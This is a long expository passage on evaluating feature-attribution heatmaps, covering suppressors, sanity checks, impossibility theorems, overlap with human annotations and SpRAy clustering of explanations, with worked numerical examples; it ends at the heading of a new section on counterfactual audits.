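A model can also make good use of a feature that is unrelated to the answer. Suppose a model predicts melanoma from a lesion's darkness, but dim rooms make every lesion look darker. Healthy skin in the same photograph shows how dim the room was, so the best rule subtracts that dimness from the lesion's measured darkness. Dimness alone doesn't predict melanoma, but the rule needs it to correct the measurement. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

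For a photograph with M = 0.8 and L = 0.3, and a baseline of 0.5 and 0.1, the lesion gets an attribution of +0.3 and the healthy skin gets −0.2. Both attributions are faithful because the rule depends on the skin. But a dermatologist would see healthy skin counting against melanoma and might ask the maintainer to stop the program from using it. That change would make the program worse in dim rooms.

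The watermark in the balanced pictures may have been a suppressor, because a network can detect the animal better by subtracting the logo over it. Clark and colleagues argue that correcting such a network would be unnecessary and could lower its accuracy. They also point out that methods score better on the usual tests of faithfulness when they highlight suppressors. The maintainer has to check the data to tell a suppressor from a shortcut. A shortcut, such as a watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, is associated with the label on its own, while a suppressor is equally common in both classes.

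### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested whether attributions reveal what is informative about the label, which is more than faithfulness requires. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their predictions. Some of the attribution to it may therefore have been faithful. Clark and colleagues compared attributions between training conditions, but not with how much the watermark changed each network's output, so the ratios cannot show how much of the attribution was unfaithful.

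They also took absolute values, which discards the signs that could have distinguished the networks. The watermark should count towards "dog" in most pictures in a confounded network, whereas in a balanced one its pixels may count both for and against "dog" and largely cancel out. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports that heatmaps from different methods look more alike when they show only magnitudes, and that its own method outperforms others by the most when the evaluation uses signs. Nobody seems to have repeated the watermark experiment with signed attributions.

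The default settings also matter, particularly the baseline of zero, which is black in these pictures. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the distance from the baseline, so a pale logo gets a larger multiplier than darker areas. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that white was zero, the networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did too, except in networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution, the alpha-beta rule and the edge detector still highlighted the watermarked area. Part of the result is therefore another case of the baseline problem, and a better baseline might reduce it.

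The figure of 2% or 3% also needs care because it combines test pictures with and without watermarks, and the presence of the watermark accounts for most of the variation among them. For watermarked cats alone, the alpha-beta ratios differ clearly on average (2.11 and 1.77), although nobody could tell from one heatmap which kind of network had produced it. All the networks shared a simple convolutional design, so other architectures may give different results.

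The study seems to have drawn no published reply by December 2026, but two later papers that planted shortcuts had more success. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examined classifiers that take an image and a text together. It compared each decision's signed attributions with those of a reference population, and flagged every decision that relied on a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those that relied on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. The test was small, with 10 or 15 inputs in each group. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which attributed decisions to concepts instead of pixels, trained models at eleven contamination rates from 0% to 100%. The average size of its attributions correlated at 0.85 and 0.82 with an accuracy gap that measured reliance on the shortcut. Both studies had other models or decisions for comparison, which someone inspecting a single heatmap doesn't have.

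### Earlier warnings

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmaps by replacing the learned weights of a network that recognised objects in photographs with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that describes the network should change. Plain gradients changed, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still produced almost the same picture of a bird when every weight was random.

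With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so even random slopes leave a noisy copy of the picture.

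In another test, the same researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, but integrated gradients still produced heatmaps with recognisable digits. An analyst could easily have accepted those heatmaps as explanations.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a heatmap can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know it exists. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, planting a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the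 time.

The methods found the tag when the images contained it. On hand X-rays, their heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). When the images contained no tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that the network had learned to use one. The methods did not detect the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

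In their reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the similarity scale because, in a toy example, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on it and an ideal heatmap 1.000. They instead trained 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without, then trained another program to tell from a heatmap which kind of network it came from. On simple shapes, the program was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this information was in a form that people often cannot see. The result softens the 2022 finding, but a maintainer with one network cannot easily use the method, because the program had learned from the heatmaps of 140 others.

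### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) showed that some failures are unavoidable. Its main theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

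The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of many straight pieces, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better in the worst case than guess randomly whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output, or whether it would have any effect.

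An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model outputs x. The other model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models. But a small increase in x at the input raises the first output and lowers the second. The attribution must account for the total change from the baseline, so it cannot also describe the slope at the input.

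A Shapley value close to zero does not in general mean that a feature has no effect, but people draw that conclusion from real attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took such values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

The theorem doesn't show how often trained models behave like the awkward ones, although the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. It doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear, as the ruler score is. It also doesn't apply to a plain gradient, which correctly describes very small changes but may be wrong about larger ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions when features are correlated, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

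Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether a feature affects the output, the maintainer varies that feature over the range of interest and checks whether the output changes. A maintainer who already has a specific suspicion often doesn't need the heatmap, but attributions are still useful for suggesting what to test.

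### Six checks

If a heatmap is going to a domain expert, the maintainer can run these checks beforehand. None of them proves faithfulness.

| Check | What a bad result means | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The heatmap depends little on what the model learned | It may still credit the wrong features |
| Delete the highlighted features | They matter less than the attribution implies, or other features can replace them | The output may have changed because the edited input looked strange |
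| Compare with an edge detector | The heatmap may only be redrawing the picture | It may be wrong in some other way |
| Compare methods | The methods measure different things, or one is failing | They may share a flaw |
| Plant a known shortcut | The method misses shortcuts of this kind | It may miss other kinds |
| Compare with a model trained without the shortcut | The heatmap cannot show whether the model learned it | The difference may come from chance in training |

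To check that a heatmap depends on the model's weights, the maintainer replaces them with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. After each layer, the maintainer recomputes the heatmap and correlates it with the original, keeping the signs. The report should state how the random weights were drawn, because *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that this affects the result. Relevance propagation needs particular attention. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its heatmaps kept the shape of a bird after several blocks of weights were randomised, while those from a modified version lost most of it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues) found that some variants hardly respond to the network's upper layers, which do much of the choosing between classes.

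The maintainer can test an attribution by deleting the features it highlights. They remove pixels from highest attribution to lowest, plot the model's probability for its original answer, and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means the probability fell sooner. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this with Grad-CAM on 200 pictures of hand signs, replacing pixels with a blurred version of the picture. The area was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for removal in random order. This is good evidence that the highlighted region matters, but any heatmap that picked out the hand would probably beat random order. An edge detector's ranking would be a harder comparison.

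Deleting a feature the model used can also leave its decision unchanged if another feature is enough by itself to produce that decision, so the maintainer should remove related features together as well as separately.

Deletion has another problem, called missingness bias: a systematic distortion of the model's outputs that arises because inputs with parts removed are unlike anything in its training data. The brain-scan network that switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas is an example. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

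bias = Σ q(c) × log[q(c) / p(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the same share for inputs with randomly deleted parts. If a network predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans but only a tenth of the altered ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero when the shares are equal. Some of the shift may be legitimate, since a black patch that covers a tumour hides it from the model. In the study's brain scans, however, the shift towards "healthy" persisted when the patches avoided the central area where tumours were most likely.

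One remedy is for the maintainer to fill the gaps with more realistic content, such as a blur or a patch that another program generates, but the new content may add evidence of its own. Retraining the model on inputs with missing parts works well, but then the attribution describes the retrained model. Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the output scores, multiplying them by a matrix and adding constants so that the model's answers on altered inputs match its answers on the originals as closely as possible. A separate correction for each proportion of deleted patches worked better than a single one. The simplest precaution is to repeat the deletion with two or three kinds of filling and see whether the conclusion changes.

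**Comparing an attribution with an edge detector's output** takes a few lines of code and needs no access to the model. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) found that popular attribution methods often did no better than edge detectors or random heatmaps at finding the features that determined the label in synthetic images. A close resemblance suggests the attribution may not describe the model, but the model may really be using edges. Blurring the edges and checking whether the model's output changes can test this.

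Comparing methods is one way to check an attribution, and agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. Two methods that disagree may both be right about different questions, especially if their baselines differ. Adebayo and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that, in a common type of network without bias terms, relevance propagation with the epsilon rule is the same calculation as multiplying each input by its gradient, and integrated gradients approximates it. Agreement among these three is therefore closer to one result than to three. LIME gives a more independent comparison because it only runs the model on altered inputs. Summing the attributions adds little here. Sarpong and Commey call it a trivial test for methods that are complete by design.

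One way to check an attribution method is to **plant a known shortcut** and see whether the method highlights it. The maintainer adds an artificial cue to one class, trains a copy of the model and confirms with edited inputs that the copy uses the cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. Their network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, showing that it relied on them, and all the attribution methods they tried highlighted the background.

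The planted cue should resemble what the maintainer is worried about. Detecting a large background is little evidence that a method would detect a small mark or a slight blur. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced a decision back to regions of the training images and found small-patch shortcuts that ordinary heatmaps missed. Their method measures how similarly a training image and the test image would adjust the network's weights, then identifies which pixels of the training image are responsible for that similarity.

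The maintainer can check a heatmap by comparing it with one from a second model, trained on the same images but without the shortcut cue, such as a watermark. Both heatmaps should be computed for the same test images, some with the cue and some without. If both models' heatmaps highlight the watermark equally, they cannot support a claim about what the model learned. The comparison should cover many images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests over a whole dataset whether the rankings differ between models.

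Each version of the model also needs several training runs, because attributions can change by chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can simultaneously describe each model correctly, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking without ties that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

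Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but it meant declaring some features tied. Averaging suits a comparison between two ways of training. A maintainer checking one model already in use should explain that model, because the average may describe a dependence that model doesn't have.

Stable heatmaps are not necessarily informative either. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several kinds of network to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. Within most of the designs that predicted well, heatmaps changed little between training runs. But one family of networks made good predictions mainly by tracking image quality, so a network can match people's judgements without using the cues that make an image look authentic to them.

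## Measuring agreement between attributions and human annotations

Once an attribution has passed these checks, the maintainer can compare it with the reasons people give. Inspecting heatmaps by eye takes too long for a large dataset, and the maintainer can easily mistake a few memorable ones for typical ones. Expressing the agreement as a number lets the maintainer sort every decision by it. The number's meaning depends on what the annotators recorded.

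### What people record

Annotators usually mark an image by drawing a rectangle around an object or a border that follows its shape. They generally do this to locate the object, not to explain a decision. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person may need only a dog's face to recognise a dog, or may need to see the ice rink to know that a round black object is a hockey puck. An outline of the object would then include more than the person used in the first case and leave out the rink in the second.

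For text, annotators mark the words or sentences that support a label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined six collections of such markings, each made under different instructions. Annotators of Wikipedia comments had to mark every personal attack, while annotators of film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence and marked only 11% of the words. An unmarked word in a film review may therefore still be relevant. Annotators also cannot mark evidence that consists of something being absent, such as the lack of an attack in a harmless comment.

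An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, and some researchers use mouse movements or clicks as a cheaper substitute. These records don't depend on what people believe about their own reasoning. However, a radiologist may look at a region for a long time to rule it out, or take in something important at a glance.

Attribute lists record the reason itself, such as "irregular border" for a skin lesion. Comparing an attribute with a heatmap requires converting the attribute into a region, which loses part of the reason. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) converted attributes into regions on electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Under medical guidelines, doctors diagnose atrioventricular block when a stretch of the trace called the PR interval lasts too long. The researchers' annotation marks the PR interval but doesn't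 record that it is too long.

An expert's outline shows where the expert looks but not why. Suppose a dermatologist judges a lesion by its irregular border and a classifier judges it by its darkness. The classifier's heatmap could still match the dermatologist's outline exactly.

### How far people agree with one another

Annotators disagree, and their disagreement limits how much agreement anyone can expect from a model. For attributes, which are either present or absent, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

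κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two dermatologists who each call half of 100 lesion borders irregular would agree on 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance and can handle more than two annotators.

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) applied it to 2,394 images of skin lesions with 5,111 outlines by 15 annotators. Average Dice was lower for malignant lesions (0.753) than for benign ones (0.791), probably because malignant lesions have less distinct borders. Dice exceeded 0.9 for 818 images, but for 23 images the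 outlines did not overlap at all.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tools. Some annotators traced the lesion by hand, some set the parameters of a flood-fill program, and some only approved an outline that software had drawn. Merging the outlines into a consensus doesn't remove the problem, because there is more than one way to merge them. *IMA++* (2025), which describes the same collection, compared a majority vote with STAPLE, another consensus algorithm, and the resulting outlines had a mean Dice of 0.86 with each other. The paper also uses the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two borders are and can reveal when one annotator has included a thin spur of pigment that barely changes the area.

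Gaze produces a graded map instead of an outline, and the Pearson correlation compares two such maps pixel by pixel:

r = Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)(Bᵢ − B̄) / √[Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)² × Σ(Bᵢ − B̄)²]

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of the two maps at pixel i, and Ā and B̄ are their averages. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) used this correlation to compare people's average gaze on 33 pictures with risk heatmaps from GPT-4o. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) also correlated individual viewers' maps with each other to see whether a model matched people only on pictures where everyone looks at the same thing.

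This human ceiling is hard to estimate. *Raising the Ceiling* (2026) reports that under the old estimation method, people appeared to predict one another's gaze less well than a computer model did on nearly all the datasets it examined. With a better way of turning scattered fixations into a smooth map, the estimates of human consistency rose and people again outperformed the model.

### When the marked words are not enough

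It is tempting to treat the human annotation as the correct answer and mark the attribution against it. Carton and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models only the words that people had marked. They used two measures, where p is the model's probability for the answer it gave to the full text:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the marked words))

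Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both run from 0 to 1. High sufficiency means the marked words are enough for the model to give the same answer. High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence drops sharply without them.

Human markings often scored poorly. In one example, an annotator checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 marked the evidence about the release but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, the annotator marked only one of two insults in a comment, so removing the marked words hardly changed the model's prediction, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. The model can also cause a low score. In a third example, a man "sits" on a couch in the text but is "laying" on it in the claim. The annotator marked the two verbs, which are all a person needs, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that they conflict.

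Although RoBERTa, a neural language model, was generally the most accurate of the four models tested, it had lower sufficiency than logistic regression or a random forest on five of the six collections. Some of this may be missingness bias, since a handful of isolated words is unlike anything RoBERTa was trained on. Carton and colleagues therefore also trained models on marked words alone, which separates how much useful information the words contain from how well a model trained on full sentences can use it.

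The scores also depend on what the model predicts when it sees nothing. Suppose a model gives "no attack" a probability of 0.95 for a full comment, 0.91 for the marked words and 0.90 for an empty text. Sufficiency is 0.96, which looks excellent, but an empty text already scores 0.95. Carton and colleagues rescale the result so that the empty text scores 0 and a perfect marking scores 1:

(0.96 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2

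On this scale, the words annotators marked in harmless comments were barely more informative than no text at all. When an attribution doesn't match the marked words, the annotator may therefore have left out something the model legitimately needs.

### Three measures of overlap

Boggust and colleagues compare a set G of features that people annotated with a set S of features that the attribution marks as important. They compute three numbers:

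- overlap over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- share of G covered = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- share of S inside G = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose a dermatologist's outline, G, contains 100 pixels, the heatmap, S, marks 60, and 45 pixels are in both. The union has 100 + 60 − 45 = 115 pixels, so overlap over union is 45/115, or 0.39. The share of G covered is 45/100 = 0.45, and the share of S inside G is 45/60 = 0.75. Most of the pixels the model used were in the lesion, but they covered less than half of it.

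Overlap over union alone would not show this, because a heatmap that covered the whole lesion and much of the skin around it could also score 0.39. Two people outlining the same benign lesion reach an average Dice coefficient of 0.79, which corresponds to an overlap over union of about 0.65. A heatmap that scored 0.65 would therefore match the outline about as well as a second annotator.

### Chance and the threshold

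Whether 0.75 is a good score depends on how much of the picture the lesion fills. If the picture has 400 pixels, the lesion fills a quarter of it, and if 60 pixels were chosen at random, on average 15 would fall inside the outline. The expected scores for these random pixels are 0.25 for the share of S inside G, 0.15 for the share of G covered, and about 0.10 for overlap over union. If someone cropped the picture until the lesion filled three quarters of it, random pixels would also score 0.75 on average.

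Gumpfer and colleagues correct for chance with the same formula as kappa. They trained four networks, one for each of four heart conditions, and measured how much of each attribution fell in the part of the trace that the guidelines specify. Random attributions put 32% to 38% there. Nine of the 13 attribution methods did worse than random on at least one condition. For example, integrated gradients put 29% of its attribution in the right region for ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), compared with 38% by chance. That region is nearly flat. The method put 96% in the right region for right bundle branch block, where the region contains the tallest spikes in the trace.

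The researchers conclude that such methods follow the height of the trace. A low score is only weak evidence for this, because the ischaemia network may have used the spikes. Integrated gradients provides better evidence, since its attributions had a mean rank correlation of 0.69 with the height of the trace and stayed positively correlated with it for all four conditions, even though the relevant regions differ. The researchers also scored the trace's height as if it were an attribution. For right bundle branch block, this put 61% in the correct region, nearly twice the chance level, without using a network. This baseline plays the same role as the edge detector, and it is harder to beat than random choice. In photographs, where the object is usually in the middle, a central blob would serve the same purpose.

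The scores also depend on the threshold, because attributions are graded and S has to be a set. This table continues the example with invented numbers for a stricter and a looser threshold:

| Threshold | Pixels in S | Shared with G | Overlap over union | Share of G covered | Share of S inside G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 60 | 45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
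| Loose | 160 | 80 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model, the picture and the heatmap are the same in all three rows, but the model seems to rely on a small part of the lesion with the strict threshold and on the lesion and its surroundings with the loose one. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within one attribution method and one way of setting the threshold. Methods that mark compact areas, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods that mark scattered pixels. A fixed quota is a problem when objects vary in size. If S always contains a quarter of the picture and the object fills half the picture, the share of G covered cannot exceed 0.5.

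One way to avoid relying on a single threshold is to report results for several, as *Secure Diagnostics* (2025) did for the share of attribution inside fractures that experts had marked on medical images. Another is to add up the attribution values without a threshold. *Soft-CAM* (2025) divides the positive attribution inside the outline by all the positive attribution in the image, which ignores evidence against the diagnosis. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports both a thresholded and an unthresholded version. It also reports a more lenient measure, which counts a marked region as covered if the heatmap touches any relevant part of it.

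Comparing by eye still involves these choices. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether heatmaps matched the objects in pictures. They drew the same attributions as masks, contour lines or continuous colours, and the style affected the answers. People were also more willing to accept a heatmap that spilled over the edge of an object than one that covered too little of it.

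An overlap score measures plausibility, even when it is well above chance. *Secure Diagnostics* found that plain gradients put more of their attribution inside the fractures than integrated gradients did, and took this to mean that plain gradients capture fracture features more consistently. But if the network partly relied on something outside the fracture, the method with the lower score would be the more accurate one. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that an overlap score will penalise a faithful heatmap if the classifier uses context. Its remedy is to report deletion tests and weight randomisation alongside the overlap.

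### Eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues combine the overlap scores with whether the prediction was right, which gives eight patterns. The examples in this table come from a network that classifies photographs. G consists of rectangles around the labelled objects, and S consists of LIME's five most important superpixels.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High overlap over union | A trailer truck; nearly the whole truck counted |
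| Sufficient subset | Right | Most of S inside G, little of G covered | A tractor; mainly the tyre counted |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low overlap over union | A snowmobile; the rider's helmet counted |
| Context dependent | Right | Most of G covered, much of S outside | A streetcar; the car and the tracks counted |
| Confuser | Wrong | High overlap over union | A moped that the network called a motor scooter |
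| Insufficient subset | Wrong | Most of S inside G, little of G covered | A shopping cart holding two dogs; the dogs' faces counted, and the network answered "whippet" |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low overlap over union | A moped in front of a church; the network answered "church" |
| Context confusion | Wrong | Most of G covered, much of S outside | A trailer truck beside a field; the network answered "harvester" |

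When the model's answers are right, the maintainer will mostly want to check the sufficient context cases, where the model relied on something outside the annotated region. A model that recognises snowmobiles by their helmeted riders might miss a snowmobile without one. The classifier that recognised a horse from a copyright tag in the corner of the picture would also have fallen into this category. Sufficient subset cases, where the model relied on only part of the annotated region, are more ambiguous. A tyre may be a poor basis for recognising tractors, or the annotator's rectangle may include more than is needed to recognise one.

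Wrong answers often reveal problems with the labels. In the confuser example, the network used the right object and gave an answer that many people would accept. The church photograph also contains a moped, but the dataset allows only one label. The shopping cart photograph has the same problem, and it also shows that a rectangle is a crude annotation, because the dogs count as part of the cart.

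The patterns also appear in text. Boggust and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts how a beer reviewer rated the aroma, using the sentences about aroma as G. In one review, the network predicted the rating correctly from "zilch", a word in the reviewer's comments on taste. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its aroma, so the network can predict aroma ratings well without using the sentences about aroma.

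Overlap over union can never be higher than either of the other two scores, so every sufficient subset with a low share of G covered also has a low overlap over union and would count as sufficient context too. A program that sorts the cases should assign the context label only when both shares are low. "High" and "low" also have no standard values. The same correct prediction would fall into different patterns under the strict and loose rows of the threshold table, so the maintainer should fix the threshold before counting cases.

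### A dermatologist and a researcher

Boggust and colleagues tried the patterns with two people. One, a dermatologist, spent 30 minutes examining a network that labelled skin lesions malignant or benign. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.822. The researchers showed the dermatologist examples of each pattern, with the lesion's outline and LIME's explanation drawn on the picture, and let the dermatologist decide what to look at next.

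The dermatologist responded well to the human-aligned cases ("obviously it does a pretty good job"). The dermatologist was also interested in the context-dependent cases, in which the network also used the skin around the lesion, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible pigment. They wondered whether the network was detecting changes too subtle for people to see. They had some concern about the sufficient-subset cases because the parts of the lesion that the network did not use sometimes contained signs of cancer.

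In the cases with little overlap, the network relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on artefacts that occurred only in the benign images. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but there were many, and the verdict was "I would discard the model."

The other participant had helped invent Sufficient Input Subsets, an attribution method that looks for a small set of words that is enough for a model to make its prediction. This researcher spent 45 minutes with beer reviews and was reassured to see that most of the selected words fell inside the sentences people had marked. But some correct predictions about a beer's appearance depended on the single word "beautiful", which could describe anything. The researcher had noticed this kind of problem before, though not as quickly for particular words.

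In some of the reviews with no overlap, the network had used sensible words and the annotations were incomplete or wrong. The researcher had skimmed these reviews in an unsorted file while developing the method and had never noticed a faulty annotation.

Each study had only one participant, so we can't tell how often such discoveries would happen, or whether the same people would have made them by looking through random examples for the same length of time. The researchers used their eight patterns as the outline for both conversations, and the second participant was assessing their own method. The faulty annotations are the firmest result, because anyone can check them by reading the reviews. The dermatologist's verdict is harder to assess because LIME greys out patches of skin, which can itself mislead a network, and the study reports no test of whether removing the artefacts changed the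 diagnosis.

Both sessions used existing annotations. When there are none, Boggust and colleagues let the user paint a region and search for the classes whose attributions best match it. In a photograph of an otterhound with a person, painting the dog's snout brought up dog breeds, and painting the person's hat brought up "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Painting the hand brought up "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", things that hands often hold or touch. The user could then check whether the network still recognises a cleaver lying on a table.

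### Finding strategies without annotations

Painting regions still requires the user to suspect something. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups the attributions themselves, so that a person can look at a few typical heatmaps instead of thousands. This is the method with which Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the horse heatmaps into four patterns. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest with layer-wise relevance propagation.
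2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to detail.
3. Score the similarity of each pair of heatmaps, for example with s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²), where ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. It is common to keep only each heatmap's nearest neighbours and set the other similarities to zero.
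4. Put the similarities in a matrix S and calculate L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D holds the sum of each row of S. The eigenvalues of L show how many groups there are.
5. Cluster the heatmaps using the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues, and inspect the groups.

The eigenvalues of L can indicate how many groups the heatmaps form. For example, if two heatmaps highlight a horse and two highlight a tag, the similarity might be 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. Ignoring each heatmap's similarity to itself, every row of S then adds up to 1.2, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The large jump after the second value, called the eigengap, indicates two groups. With thousands of heatmaps, the jump is often less clear.

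A large eigengap for the aeroplane class led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the strips of padding. When they changed how the software padded the pictures, the network's output changed considerably, which confirmed the finding.

SpRAy needs no annotations, but someone has to interpret the groups it finds. The heatmaps in a group are similar, but the group may not represent a separate strategy. For example, the copyright tag produced two groups because it sits in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. Aligning the heatmaps helps when a cue can appear anywhere, so *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps its heatmaps to a standard brain before clustering. If a model uses the same shortcut in every picture, all the heatmaps may form one group, which a person has to recognise as suspicious.

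Delzer and Bender tested how well the groups match a known shortcut, which matters because some repair methods need to know which pictures contain it. They used sets of 1,000 pictures in which the shortcut nearly always went with one label, leaving as few as ten pictures for each exception. With drawings of squares, where the shortcut was background brightness, SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly. It did much worse with portraits in which a watermark was bold for smiling people and faint for others. Only 20% of the 30 pictures it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. In a task where hair colour went with gender, they found no usable groups, and the heatmaps often clustered by background colour instead.

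Even in the successful cases, standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points on a plane and drew the boundaries by hand. They tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same groups. SpRAy does have one advantage over inspecting heatmaps. It can cluster attributions from a network's deeper layers, which can separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as texture and colour.

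In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used SpRAy as one of several tests. They trained networks on 990 brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. Many such studies first use software to remove the skull from the scan, which here raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. To find out why, they reduced the scans to pure black and white, which destroys tissue texture but keeps the brain's shape. Accuracy on the scans without skulls stayed between 78% and 82%, so the networks could do nearly as well from shape alone. The average heatmaps highlighted the contour that the software had cut.

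The researchers trained eight versions of the network on differently prepared scans and used SpRAy to examine heatmap groups closely for three of them. Only one of the three, trained on black-and-white scans with the skull left in, had groups that lined up with patients and healthy people. One of its groups gave weight to the skull, which isn't expected to show Alzheimer's disease. On new scans from other Austrian studies, the performance of the network trained on ordinary scans without skulls fell from 82% to 73%, and two of those trained on black-and-white versions fell to 58% and 52%. The skull-removal software had left systematically different brain volumes in the two sets of scans.

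## Auditing a model with counterfactuals and domain experts

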